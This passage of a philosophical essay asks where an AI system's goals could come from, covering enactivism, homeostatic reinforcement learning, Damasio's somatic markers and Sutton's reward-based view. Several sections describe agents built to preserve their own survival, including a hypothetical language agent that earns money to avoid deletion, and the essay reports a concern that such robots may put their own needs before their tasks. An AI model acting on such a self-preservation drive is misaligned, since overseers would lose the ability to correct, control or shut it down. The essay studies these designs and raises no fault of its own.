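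### A program that can die

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, an August 2026 paper, turn Birhane and McGann's three features into conditions for artificial systems. A system x has synthetic linguistic agency if

SLA(x) = E(x) and LP(x) and Pr(x).

E(x), embodiment, requires a lasting body, real or simulated, whose condition affects what the system can do and which bears the consequences. LP(x), linguistic participation, requires that the system and a partner change each other's later behaviour through words or signs. Pr(x), precariousness, requires that the system help to regulate the conditions it needs to continue, and that those conditions can fail.

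Chen and Chen conclude that an ordinary chatbot meets none of the conditions and that six existing systems meet all three. In one, four language agents lose power every turn and, unless they negotiate transfers, shut down permanently when it runs out. The standard seems to be applied unevenly, though. Another of the six qualifies even though teammates can revive an agent that has lost its health, while a version of the game *Among Us* gets only partial credit for precariousness because elimination is just an event in the game.

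They then built an agent that starts with 350 points of health, which can only fall, and dies at zero. In each encounter, a scripted partner makes a request in polite or businesslike wording, and the agent chooses among four actions. A partner who receives a message may protect the agent for that round. The table gives the approximate loss of health for a new agent, before random variation.

| Action | Loss if protected | Loss if not protected |
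|---|---|---|
| Refuse silently | No protection possible | 4.00 |
| Refuse and appeal for protection | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| Answer and appeal for protection | 1.75 | 5.75 |
| Answer and offer an exchange | 1.75 | 5.75 |

If p is the chance that an answer brings protection, the agent loses 5.75 − 4p points on average by answering and 4 points by staying silent. Answering therefore loses fewer points when p is above about 44 percent. The agent doesn't know p at first. It estimates p from earlier encounters, giving more weight to those with similarly worded requests or the same partner, and usually picks the action it expects will keep it alive longest. Its replies are fixed texts, not written by a language model.

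In half of the simulated societies, partners tended to reward agents for answering polite requests with appeals and businesslike requests with offers of exchange. In the other half, they tended to reward the reverse. Over 60 encounters, agents in the two kinds of society learned opposite habits. In the first of two sets of 200 agents, 69 percent of answers then took the form that worked in the agent's society, compared with 48 percent when the software ignored the wording and the partner. Taking the wording and partner into account prolonged the agents' remaining lives by 5.3 percent in one set and 5.8 percent in the other.

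The agent's own health affected its choices much less. Chen and Chen lowered it from a level that left about 50 rounds of life to a level that left about one. Compared with a version that couldn't take its health into account, this shifted only about 5 percentage points of probability between actions. This is probably because, in their design, a weak body multiplies the damage from every action by nearly the same factor, so the best action mostly stays the best until the agent is close to death.

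To isolate the effect of precariousness, they ran the same agents under three rules: damage accumulated until death, the software restored health after every round, or health never changed. Choosing the right kind of answer raised the chance of protection by about 30 percentage points under all three rules, but it left the agent healthier in the next round only under the first. That difference confirms that the software worked as intended, but it was almost certain in advance because the other two rules prevent choices from affecting later health.

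An enactivist should accept the agent as a model of how words can affect a speaker's survival, but not as something that acts for itself. It doesn't make or repair its body, and can only slow a decline that the designers programmed. The designers also trained it to maximise remaining life by using a bodily variable as the learning signal. Its death is final only inside the simulation, because the researchers repeatedly restarted agents from saved copies to compare different futures. Chen and Chen concede that they haven't met the stronger target of self-production and norms that come from a system's own organisation.

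### Proofs and causes

People have many goals that don't help keep them alive. A mathematician might skip dinner to work on a proof, for example. If all norms came from the needs of cells, her goal would be hard to explain.

Enactivists answer that people maintain more than their cells. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a second kind of self-maintenance, in which habits support one another and together form an identity. A mathematician's habits lead her to problems, and working on problems strengthens the habits. If she stopped, that way of life would weaken even if her body stayed healthy. Barandiaran and Almendros use their own paper as an example. A philosopher tries to write it well because doing so is part of interests and plans that depend on preserving an identity.

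This accounts for the proof reasonably well, but dying for a cause is harder to explain. Jaeger treats self-sacrifice as an exception and says that most cases benefit offspring, relatives or other members of the species. This shows how a willingness to die could evolve, but it doesn't show that the standard of success comes from the individual's own persistence, because the individual is gone. Appealing to identity doesn't remove the difficulty either. A prisoner may let herself be executed because betraying her friends would make her someone else, but her habits also end when she dies.

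The enactivist can say that a goal may arise from self-maintenance and later turn against it. This is plausible, since the prisoner formed her loyalties during a life in which much was at stake for her. But then self-maintenance explains how someone comes to have goals of her own, not what each goal aims at. This reply also makes habits more important than metabolism, and habits are easier to imagine in a machine. A language agent with a permanent memory might work in certain ways because it reads in its notes that it should, and keep writing those notes because it works that way. An enactivist would have to show why this loop is not a rudimentary identity, or insist that habits count only in a body that can die.

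### Software that has to earn its keep

Suppose a language agent sells its work online and pays for its own computing. If its account reaches zero, its hosting company deletes it. The agent's existence, like a bacterium's, then depends on what it does.

Whether it regulates itself in response to this risk depends on its behaviour. An agent that did the same work whatever its balance would be at risk but not responding to it. One that took on more paid work and used fewer tokens as its balance fell would be more like the bacterium that swims towards sugar. It could also choose its own customers and start its own projects, which would largely meet the third condition. People who define agency by behaviour alone would call it an agent without considering its account.

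For enactivists, the first condition is the main obstacle. The agent pays for its computers but doesn't produce them, and its work doesn't build or repair its own network. Dependence on others doesn't by itself disqualify the agent, since infants depend on their parents and every animal depends on other organisms for food. But an infant turns milk into its own tissue, whereas the money the agent receives and spends doesn't change its weights.

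The source of the norm is also doubtful. The agent needs money only because the company has a rule about unpaid bills. If the company changed the rule, the agent could run just as well without earning anything. A working bacterium, by contrast, needs energy whatever rules anyone makes. However, the agent's computers need electricity, and somebody has to pay for it, so the rule charges the agent for a real physical need.

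Such software would therefore have something at stake, but in a weaker sense than a cell does. The gap would narrow if the software also controlled robots that replaced worn parts, built new computers and kept the power running, so that the whole installation maintained itself. Jaeger would still object that engineers had designed the parts and separated software from hardware. The installation might qualify under the 2009 definition, which requires a particular kind of organisation but not a particular material.

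## The view that goals come from regulating bodily needs

A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock when its battery runs low. It didn't build its battery and can't repair it, so enactivists would say it has no needs. Other researchers, many of them neuroscientists, trace goals to homeostasis, which requires only that a system have internal variables and act to keep them in range. A machine could do this without being alive. In the mid-twentieth century the psychiatrist Ross Ashby built such a machine, the homeostat, which changed its own connections until its variables settled back into range. On this view, a language agent that pays for its own computing would have a need if it worked to keep its balance above zero, even though it couldn't rebuild its computers.

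The best-known defender of the view is the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose argument began with brain damage.

### Patients who reasoned well and decided badly

Elliot, one of Damasio's patients, lost part of both frontal lobes, just above the eye sockets, to a tumour. *The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reports that his attention, working memory and knowledge of social rules seemed unimpaired, and that he did better than normal on many tests. But he could no longer plan ahead, and he chose unsuitable friends and business partners. Patients with similar damage also reacted weakly to emotional pictures and events, and Damasio concluded that the lack of emotion caused the bad decisions.

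Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. When a person considers an option, the body reacts as it did to similar outcomes in the past, perhaps with a tightening stomach. The brain uses this reaction, the marker, to discard bad options before reasoning about the rest in detail. Damasio allows for a shortcut in which the brain predicts the body's reaction instead of waiting for it. If he is right about the shortcut, a decision can draw on a model of a body without any reaction from the body itself, and a machine might imitate this process.

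Damasio's group tested the hypothesis with a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task. Players draw 100 cards from four decks and try to win as much play money as possible, without knowing how the decks differ.

| | Decks A and B | Decks C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Win on every card | $100 | $50 |
| Total losses per ten cards | $1,250 | $250 |
| Net result per ten cards | −$250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually move to decks C and D, while patients like Elliot keep drawing from A and B. For *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the group also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Healthy players began to sweat more before drawing from a risky deck. The patients did not, though they reacted normally after wins and losses. In a 1997 study, the group stopped the game every ten cards to ask players what they knew. The healthy players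 seemed to sweat and choose differently before they could say which decks were bad. Half of the patients worked out which decks were bad but still drew from them.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the Iowa group had been too vague in asking players to tell all they knew about the game. They instead asked 20 players to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. At every stage, most players could name a deck that had served them well so far, and they named such a deck more reliably than they chose one. Unconscious markers were therefore not needed to explain why healthy players chose well.

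In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that somatic markers can be conscious or unconscious. They hypothesized that emotional signals help people act on what they know, and argued that this explains why patients kept choosing decks they knew were bad.

Maia and McClelland (2005) argue that the order of the cards could explain the patients' poor play. Decks A and B look better at first, so players have to give up an early preference, and people with this kind of brain damage often struggle to reverse something they have learned. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards to remove the early advantage, patients played about as well as healthy people, although they should still have lacked markers. Bechara and colleagues hold that reversing a preference itself requires an emotional signal to stop. Maia and McClelland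 answer that the damaged area connects directly to brain regions that select actions, so the signal doesn't have to pass through the body. They don't claim to have disproved the hypothesis. Dunn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and point to a shortage of evidence that feedback from the body causes good play.

Even if Damasio is right about the patients, their behavior doesn't show where goals come from. They wanted to win and reacted when they lost, but they couldn't let future losses guide their choices. Emotion doesn't always help people make such choices. Bechara and colleagues mention tasks on which such patients decide better than healthy people.

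### Whose goals?

Kingson Man and Damasio extended the argument from patients to machines in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and Man and Damasio object that this definition doesn't specify whose goals they are. They propose that an intelligent agent should have self-preservation as a goal of its own that takes priority over its other goals.

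Man and Damasio argue that in animals with minds, feelings express the condition of the body. An animal senses through hunger how it is doing, and the hunger moves it to act. A machine would need something comparable, so they look to soft robotics, in which engineers build robots from flexible materials. Some of these materials can detect where they are damaged, and some can heal. LeCun's planning machine could also register a low battery as a cost, but Man and Damasio want the machine's own material to be vulnerable. They suggest that the machine might then care about what it does, though their article only proposes one.

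### How need sets the value of a meal

Keramati and Gutkin (2014) had already given the underlying idea a mathematical form in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Theories of learning usually assume that animals seek reward, but often define reward as whatever animals seek, which is circular. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by defining reward in terms of the body's state.

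Each regulated variable, such as blood sugar or temperature, has a set point. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points. The reward from an outcome is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

Suppose energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, and D is the squared distance from that set point. A meal adds 3 units of energy.

| Energy before the meal | Energy after | D before | D after | Reward |
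|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The same meal is worth three times as much to the hungrier animal and is unpleasant to one that has eaten enough. The animal's condition determines the value of food, so nobody has to assign it in advance.

With several variables, one need can crowd out another. The general formula raises each distance from a set point to the power n, adds the results and takes the m-th root. With n = 4 and m = 2, shortfalls of x in energy and y in water give

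D = √(x⁴ + y⁴).

For energy alone, D is again the squared distance, so an animal at level 7 that isn't thirsty still gets a reward of 9 from the meal. If it is also 6 units short of water, the meal lowers D only from 37.1 to 36, a reward of 1.1. This fits experiments in which hunger suppresses sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that seeking reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent if the animal gives less weight to later rewards. Without that condition the theory fails, because the rewards along any path add up to D at the start minus D at the end. An animal that goes from 4 to 7 to 10 collects 27 + 9 = 36. One that first starves down to 1 and then eats until it reaches 10 also collects −45 + 81 = 36. If a reward counts for 0.9 as much one step later, the totals become 35.1 and 27.9, so the safer path earns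 more reward.

A thermostat reacts only after the temperature has changed, but animals often act beforehand. In one experiment, animals received a signal before each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they got the signal without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because warming up early led to smaller deviations from normal temperature and therefore more reward.

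The theory also has to explain why animals seek rewards that meet no need, such as saccharin, which has no calories. It must also explain why thirsty animals learn to peck a key that delivers water to the mouth, but not one that delivers it straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin explain both by supposing that the brain estimates from taste how much an outcome will reduce the drive, and treats that estimate as the reward. A goal can therefore arise from regulating the body without meeting a bodily need. Later researchers have applied the theory to single nutrients. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding*, for example, uses it to explain why the brain's dopamine response to the taste of salt depends on whether an animal lacks sodium.

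All of this concerns the body's need for food, water and warmth. The article mentions chess only as something people don't play when they are hungry. The theory explains why hunger would interrupt a game, but not why someone who has eaten would want to play.

### A network that adjusts its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a small network whose outputs affect how well it works. Its task is to recognise handwritten digits, and the variable it regulates is its learning rate, which sets how much each example changes its weights. A network with a low rate adapts slowly when the world changes, while one with a high rate soon overwrites what it has learned. Recognising a digit from 5 to 9 can raise the rate, and recognising one from 0 to 4 can lower it. Man and colleagues compare the digits to coffee and beer. After every hundred images, the program does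 the following:

1. The network labels the current image, say as a 7.
2. The program works out what the learning rate would be after "ingesting" a 7, which raises it by a tenth of its starting value.
3. It simulates training on the last hundred images twice, once at the current rate and once at the new one, and checks how many of the images the network then labels correctly.
4. If the new rate gives better results, the network ingests the digit and adopts the rate. Otherwise it rejects the digit and nothing changes.

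The researchers made the world unstable by repeatedly picking two digits and swapping their labels, so that, for example, every image of a 0 counted as a 9 and every image of a 9 counted as a 0. They compared the network with one that kept its starting rate and one whose rate changed at random.

When labels never changed, the network with a constant learning rate worked best. The homeostatic network was only slightly less accurate with up to about 10 label swaps in each pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every hundred images, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also coped when periods of less and more frequent swaps alternated. It raised its learning rate quickly when swaps became more frequent but hardly lowered it afterwards, which may have reduced its accuracy in later periods with fewer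 swaps. Results were similar on a second set of images, which showed clothes.

The experiment shows that a network can benefit from adjusting its learning rate, but not that it benefits from having needs. Man and colleagues say that the network is vulnerable because a digit it misreads may affect it in ways it did not predict. In their pseudocode, however, the effect depends on the network's label, not on the true digit. A 2 misread as a 7 raises the rate just as a real 7 would. The label decides only whether the program tries a higher or lower rate, and the program then keeps whichever rate works better. An ordinary program that chose the direction by tossing a coin should adapt in much the same way.

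The constant rate was also a weak baseline, because the researchers set it at the homeostatic network's starting value and a higher one might have worked better with the swaps. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with standard methods for adjusting the size of training steps, such as Adam.

### What multimodal models lack

Damasio and others have since applied the argument to multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is sensing and acting on the world, from internal embodiment, which is monitoring and regulating one's own state. Robots controlled by language models have some external embodiment, but the researchers know of no multimodal model with internal embodiment.

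They think this absence limits understanding as well as motivation. A dinner guest who hears "Where is the salt?" draws on where she is sitting, how she would pick up the salt and what the speaker probably wants. In their view, a model lacks the body it would need to work any of this out. They also showed models about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human body, a pattern people recognise at once. Gemini 2.0 mistook the dots for a constellation. Later versions, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised the figure but were still confused when it was turned by 20 degrees.

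The dots are weak evidence for internal embodiment, because recognising them is a visual task. Kadambi and colleagues expect more training and better designs to fix such failures. They argue that people interpret the dots through experience of their own movements, but they report no test in which giving a model internal states improved its performance.

They do describe how to run such a test. A model would control a simulated agent with variables such as energy and temperature, and would have to rest or look for food even when this conflicted with its task. Keramati and Gutkin's formula illustrates how this conflict might look. If finishing the task is worth 15, an agent with an energy level of 4 should eat first, because the meal is worth 27. At level 7 the meal is worth only 9, so the agent should finish the task first.

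Man and colleagues worry that robots built to preserve themselves may be hard to control if they put their own needs before their tasks, and suggest giving them feelings for others as well. Some experimental support for this idea comes from work cited by Kadambi and colleagues, in which learning agents helped one another only when the researchers had coupled their homeostatic states, so that a shortage in one also affected the other.

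The meal example shows how coupling could work. Suppose an agent at its set point of 10 gives 3 units of food to a partner at level 4. The agent's drive rises by 9 and its partner's falls by 27. If the agent weights its partner's drive by w, its reward for giving is 27w − 9, which is positive when w is more than a third. However, the designers choose w, so they decide how generous the agent is.

Other researchers have used the same kind of reward with more capable learners. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, the agents learn with deep neural networks and have to feed themselves over long periods. They too are simulations with needs that the researchers specified.

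### Needs as predictions

Active inference describes regulation as a kind of prediction. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. When a prediction is wrong, the brain can either revise it or make it come true through action. If a person's body is colder than her brain predicts, she puts on a coat rather than coming to expect a lower temperature. Kadambi and colleagues explain that the brain holds predictions about the inside of the body especially firmly, because survival depends on keeping conditions there within narrow limits.

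The theory is mathematically close to Keramati and Gutkin's, as *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also notes. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability of finding the body in a given state, −ln p(h). If the probabilities form a bell curve around the set point h\*, with variance σ², then

−ln p(h) = (h − h\*)² / 2σ² + a constant.

With a variance of one half, surprise is the squared distance from the set point plus a constant. Subtracting the surprise after a meal from the surprise before it cancels the constant, so the meal at level 4 reduces surprise by 27, the same amount by which it reduced the drive.

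A language model also learns by prediction, but Giovanni Pezzulo and colleagues argued in 2024 that genuine understanding requires learning through action. Animals learn about the world while acting to stay alive, and their actions test their predictions, whereas a language model learns passively from what others have written.

Meta's V-JEPA 2 counts against a strong version of this claim, because it learned mostly by watching videos and could still plan a robot's movements. Passive learning can evidently supply much of what a machine needs to act, but V-JEPA 2's goals came from the user.

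The neuroscientist Anil Seth also starts from the brain's prediction and control of the body, but his main conclusion is about consciousness. He argues that emotions and the experience of being a self depend on this control, and he doubts that computation alone could make a machine conscious. Having experiences is different from acting towards goals, however. A robot vacuum regulates its battery, presumably without feeling anything, and a completely paralysed person can be in pain without being able to act. Even if Seth is right, a machine without experiences might still have goals.

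Man and Damasio predict that their machines would have "equivalents to feeling", which could mean either a signal that functions like hunger or hunger that the machine actually feels. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents already have a simple version of such a signal, but none of the experiments with homeostatic agents tests whether the agents feel hunger.

### One more number in the code

A programmer can define a variable called "energy", set its target to 10 and reward a program for staying close to it. Renaming the variable "points" would not change how the program runs. It is hard to see how such a number could give the program a goal of its own, since the programmer chose it, just as a game's designer chooses what counts as winning at chess.

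Man and colleagues object that the values earlier systems kept in range were arbitrary and had no tie to the system's ability to work. They cite simulated robots built by the enactivist Di Paolo, which learned to find a light again after he inverted their vision. They chose to regulate the learning rate because it does have this tie. If the rate falls to zero, the network stops learning, whatever the variable is called. Battery charge is also tied to a robot's ability to work, since a robot with an empty battery stops moving.

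The tie determines what happens when a variable leaves its range, but not whether the system should avoid leaving it. An engineer could program the robot vacuum to drain its battery as fast as possible, and the battery would work just as before. Man and colleagues' network has the same problem. They write that the object of its game is to keep playing, but the program selects one learning rate over another only because it leads to more correct labels. People supplied those labels and decided that the task was to get them right.

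A defender can reply that animals didn't choose their standards either, just as the bacterium didn't. Keramati and Gutkin treat set points as values that evolution adjusted. If a set point from outside can't give a machine a goal of its own, it is unclear how keeping warm can be a person's own goal.

Animals' set points still differ from a robot's, because animals with badly wrong set points died, whereas a designer can pick any number. Engineers could copy this process by giving simulated robots different set points and keeping the ones that last longest. Man and colleagues don't think this would be enough, because it only removes the agents that fail the designer's standard, and the agents aren't aware of this. But bacteria aren't aware of natural selection either, so the objection about awareness would apply to them too.

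## The view that goals come from reward gained by experience

Keramati and Gutkin define reward as a fall in a bodily drive. In reinforcement learning more generally, the reward can be any number that scores what happens after an action, such as points in a video game. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, thinks such a number defines a goal for the system that learns to increase it, whether or not the system has a body to maintain. He thinks a language model trained to predict text has no goal.

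### Sutton's objection to language models

In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutton what language models lack. Sutton's answer rests on John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A goal makes some actions better than others. In chess, for example, a good move is one that helps a player win. Text shows a model what somebody wrote in a given situation and implies that the model should write the same, but it usually doesn't show whether that was a good thing to write.

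Suppose a user asks how to loosen a rusted bolt, and a model recommends heating it because people often recommend that. The user tries it and ruins the part. The model's weights stay the same, so the next user gets the same advice. Sutton says such a model can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. It also can't find out that its advice was wrong, because learning to predict text gave it no standard for good advice.

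Patel pointed out that a model can sensibly answer a question about what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed, but he doesn't count this as a real prediction, since the model doesn't change when the user says something other than what it predicted. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is itself a goal. Sutton replied that a goal has to involve changing the world, and a system that only predicts incoming tokens has no influence on them.

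Sutton probably underestimates how much a text predictor learns about events. Many texts report what happened after somebody did something, so a model has to predict the result of an experiment to predict the end of a laboratory report. But it can't choose the experiment or discover that the report is wrong. His argument about goals depends only on this limitation, so it would hold even if the model knew a great deal about the world.

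### Scoring words and scoring consequences

The two kinds of training measure different things. For a text with tokens y₁ to yₙ, training to predict text lowers the loss

L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)].

If the model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.8, that token adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gives it only 0.1, the token adds 2.30. Reinforcement learning instead favours actions with a high value of

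Q(s, a) = expected value of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where s is the situation, a is the action, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that follow. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the first formula, the text is fixed before the model makes its prediction. If the model predicts "Lyon" where the text has "Paris", the rest of the text doesn't change. In the second formula, the action affects which situation comes next, and later rewards depend on that situation. Suppose a player in a video game can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. With a discount of 0.9, Q is 1 for the coin and 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the door, so the door is the better choice only because it leads to the treasure.

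### Learning before the reward arrives

Some rewards come very late. Patel asked how a system could learn from something like selling a company after ten years of work. Sutton's answer was the *value function*, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from the current situation. After each step, the system compares its new estimate with its old one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the estimate before the step, V(s′) the estimate after it, and r any reward received on the way. In chess, a win might count as 1 and anything else as 0. If a player captures a piece and the estimated value rises from 0.5 to 0.7, then with no discounting δ is 0.2. The capture gets credit at once, long before the game ends. Likewise, a founder who signs a large customer can learn from the improved prospects of the company.

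In *Animals vs Ghosts*, a commentary on the interview, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) doubts that this explains how people handle rewards ten years away. He thinks people do something other than reinforcement learning, which he doesn't identify in the commentary.

According to the commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever compared emotions to a value function in a November 2025 interview with Patel. He suggested that emotions tell people whether something is going well or badly while they are still doing it. For example, a job applicant whose heart sinks halfway through an interview can tell that her last answer was a mistake before she gets the rejection letter.

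The suggestion fits Damasio's patients quite well. They reacted to wins and losses but didn't sweat before drawing from a risky deck, as if they registered rewards but had no estimate of future rewards. But the suggestion also fits Maia and McClelland's explanation, in which the patients have trouble reversing a preference. They would then have an estimate but be slow to revise it when decks A and B turned bad. So the analogy doesn't settle whether good decisions need signals from the body.

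This view also leaves out part of what emotions do. Fear and grief are both unpleasant, but they lead to different behaviour, which a single number for "going badly" can't explain. A value function can't be the source of a person's goals either, because it estimates a reward that something else has to define.

### Rewards from measurable consequences

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led the development of the Go program AlphaGo. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems will soon learn mostly from the results of their own actions instead of from human data. They imagine agents that keep learning for months or years, as animals do. For instance, a health assistant could track a user's sleep and activity and learn which of its recommendations helped.

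Silver and Sutton distinguish two kinds of reward. With *human prejudgement*, an expert judges an action before anyone knows its effects. A *grounded* reward is based on the action's measured effects. (Harnad used "grounded" differently, to discuss the meaning of symbols.) For example, an expert who reads a cake recipe and approves of it is prejudging it, while someone who bakes the cake and reports how it tastes provides a grounded reward. They think prejudgement limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent can't learn a strategy if the expert fails to see its merits.

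They make a similar argument about reasoning. An agent trained 300 years ago to imitate human thinking might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and one trained a thousand years ago might have reasoned in religious terms. People moved beyond these ways of thinking by making predictions and testing them, which an agent that only imitates cannot do.

Their main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's program for proving mathematical theorems. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But mathematics suits this method unusually well, because software can check a proof completely and with little computation.

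For everyday tasks, Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could choose and combine measurements into a reward that suits the user's goal. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent learns to increase this reward, and the network adjusts how it calculates the reward based on how satisfied she says she is. This adjustment is necessary because a measurement can improve without the user getting what she wanted. For example, an agent rewarded only for steps might have her walk at midnight instead of sleeping. Her feedback can correct this only if she notices the problem and reports it.

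Such goals are assigned, since they come from users and designers. Sutton doesn't see this as a defect. He told Patel that the reward function is arbitrary and might reward winning at chess or, for a squirrel, getting nuts. He would also give some reward for understanding the environment better, but that too would be a designer's choice.

### Which learners have goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) explains why reinforcement learning might give a system a goal when other training doesn't. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory that an action is behaviour governed by thought. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Seeing red pellets puts its visual system into a certain state, and learning connects that state to pecking. For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and the pecking it causes is an action.

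Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would also pass this test. It learned to output "panda" when an internal pattern associated with pandas appeared. But its outputs don't seem to be attempts to bring anything about. Butlin compares AlexNet to a heart, which has the function of pumping blood but no goal.

Butlin therefore adds the condition that the learning process must take account of how the system's outputs affect its later inputs, and must promote some kind of feedback over a whole episode. The video game player meets it when it learns to pass up the coin and open the door. AlexNet doesn't, because the next picture in its training was the same however it classified the last one. The table gives his verdict on several kinds of system.

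| System | Agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Game player trained by reinforcement learning | Yes | It learned which actions lead to later rewards |
| The same player with its weights frozen | Yes | That learning still explains its actions |
| A network trained to copy the player's moves | No | Its training took no account of what the moves led to |
| A program that learns which slot machine pays best | Generally no | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next |
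| A planner whose programmer supplied a complete model of its world | No | It learned nothing |
| A language model trained only to predict text | No | Its outputs in training didn't affect its later inputs |

Butlin argues that feeding a language model's tokens back to it as input doesn't make it an agent if training never scored it on what those tokens made possible. Even planning ahead, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did with its rhyme, would not be agency in his view if a text predictor did it only because planning makes the next word easier to predict.

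Butlin doesn't say whether reasoning models meet his condition, and his examples could support either answer. While a model such as R1-Zero was learning, the tokens it produced became its own later input, and the reward depended on the complete solution. If each token is an output, the model learned to write steps because they helped it reach a correct answer, which seems to meet the condition. But Butlin treats a whole sentence as one output when he discusses translation programs. If a whole solution is one output, R1-Zero gave a single answer to each question, got its reward and moved on to an unrelated question, much like the program with the slot machines. A language agent trained to repair websites meets the condition more clearly, because its commands change what it finds in the next log.

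Butlin's view may be hardest to accept when it is applied to copies. If two networks would make the same moves in every situation but only one had learned from consequences, he would call only that one an agent. He accepts this, and also accepts that a perfect duplicate of a person who came into existence by chance would not be an agent at first. The same question arises for DeepSeek's small models, which learned by imitating solutions from R1. They might lack a goal that R1 has, even where they write the same thing. People who want to predict what a system will do have little reason to adopt this distinction, but it can still matter for explaining why the system does it.

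Butlin's theory gives reasons to assign goals to a whole system, and not just functions to its parts. It doesn't require the goal to come from the system's own condition, and he sets aside accounts such as Barandiaran's that focus on living things. By his definition, a game-playing program is an agent but a bacterium that swims towards sugar without having learned to is not, while enactivists hold the reverse. Butlin leaves a proper comparison with animals and other organisms for later work.

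### Episodes one token long

Patel replied to Sutton that predicting text is already a kind of reinforcement learning with a very short horizon. Training compares the model's predicted token with the actual one and adjusts the weights, so each episode lasts one token.

The mathematics partly supports him. If a guess earns 1 when it matches the text and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is p, the probability that the model gives the correct token. How fast p changes as the weights change is

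slope of p = p × slope of log p.

For any one token, raising the expected reward therefore moves the weights in the same direction as lowering the loss, but by a different amount. When p is 0.01, raising the reward moves them a hundredth as far.

But the comparison works only because the episode ends after one token, so the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … has only its first term and the guess can't affect any later situation. This is another version of the slot machines, which Butlin excludes for this reason. Sutton gave Patel a different answer, that a text predictor learns from examples of what it should have done, which it will never have in normal life.

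Patel argues more convincingly that imitation prepares a model for longer episodes. A network with random weights would write gibberish and never earn a reward for solving a mathematics problem. R1-Zero could learn from reward because its base model, trained on text, already solved some of the problems. Sutton rejects the idea that text gives a model prior knowledge. He says prior knowledge has to be an initial belief about what is true or right, and predicting text doesn't define what is right. But once somebody adds a reward, it provides a standard for judging the habits the model learned from text, so those habits can serve as a starting point even if nothing made them right or wrong before.

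Sutton also objects on historical grounds, arguing in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that improve with more computation have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. AlphaGo started with games played by people, whereas its successor AlphaZero learned Go only by playing against itself and became stronger. Sutton admits that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful, but says it always has been in practice, perhaps because researchers become attached to it. Karpathy answers that Go is a simple, closed world and that nobody has found a comparable method for the messy real world.

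### Squirrels and zebras

Sutton also cites animals as evidence that learning from experience is enough. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence, and squirrels learn without schooling. Patel objected that children imitate adults. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that nobody could work out alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare the meat safely, so people have to copy the skill from their elders, who learned it from theirs.

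Sutton accepts Henrich's account but sees such learning as a small addition to trial and error. A child can hear the word "Paris", but nobody can show her which of her muscle movements will produce the sound, so she has to try movements and listen to the results. Training on text differs because the model receives the exact token it should have produced. Copying still matters to the child, since she would never have tried to say "Paris" if she hadn't heard it.

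Karpathy agrees that animals don't learn from examples of correct actions, but he denies that they start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. It couldn't do that if it began by moving its muscles at random, as a reinforcement learning system typically does. Evolution built most of the skill into its brain before birth. Engineers can't repeat evolution, so they train models on documents from the internet instead, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution". He concludes that companies are making imperfect copies of what people have written, more like ghosts than animals, and that reinforcement learning may or may not make them more like animals.

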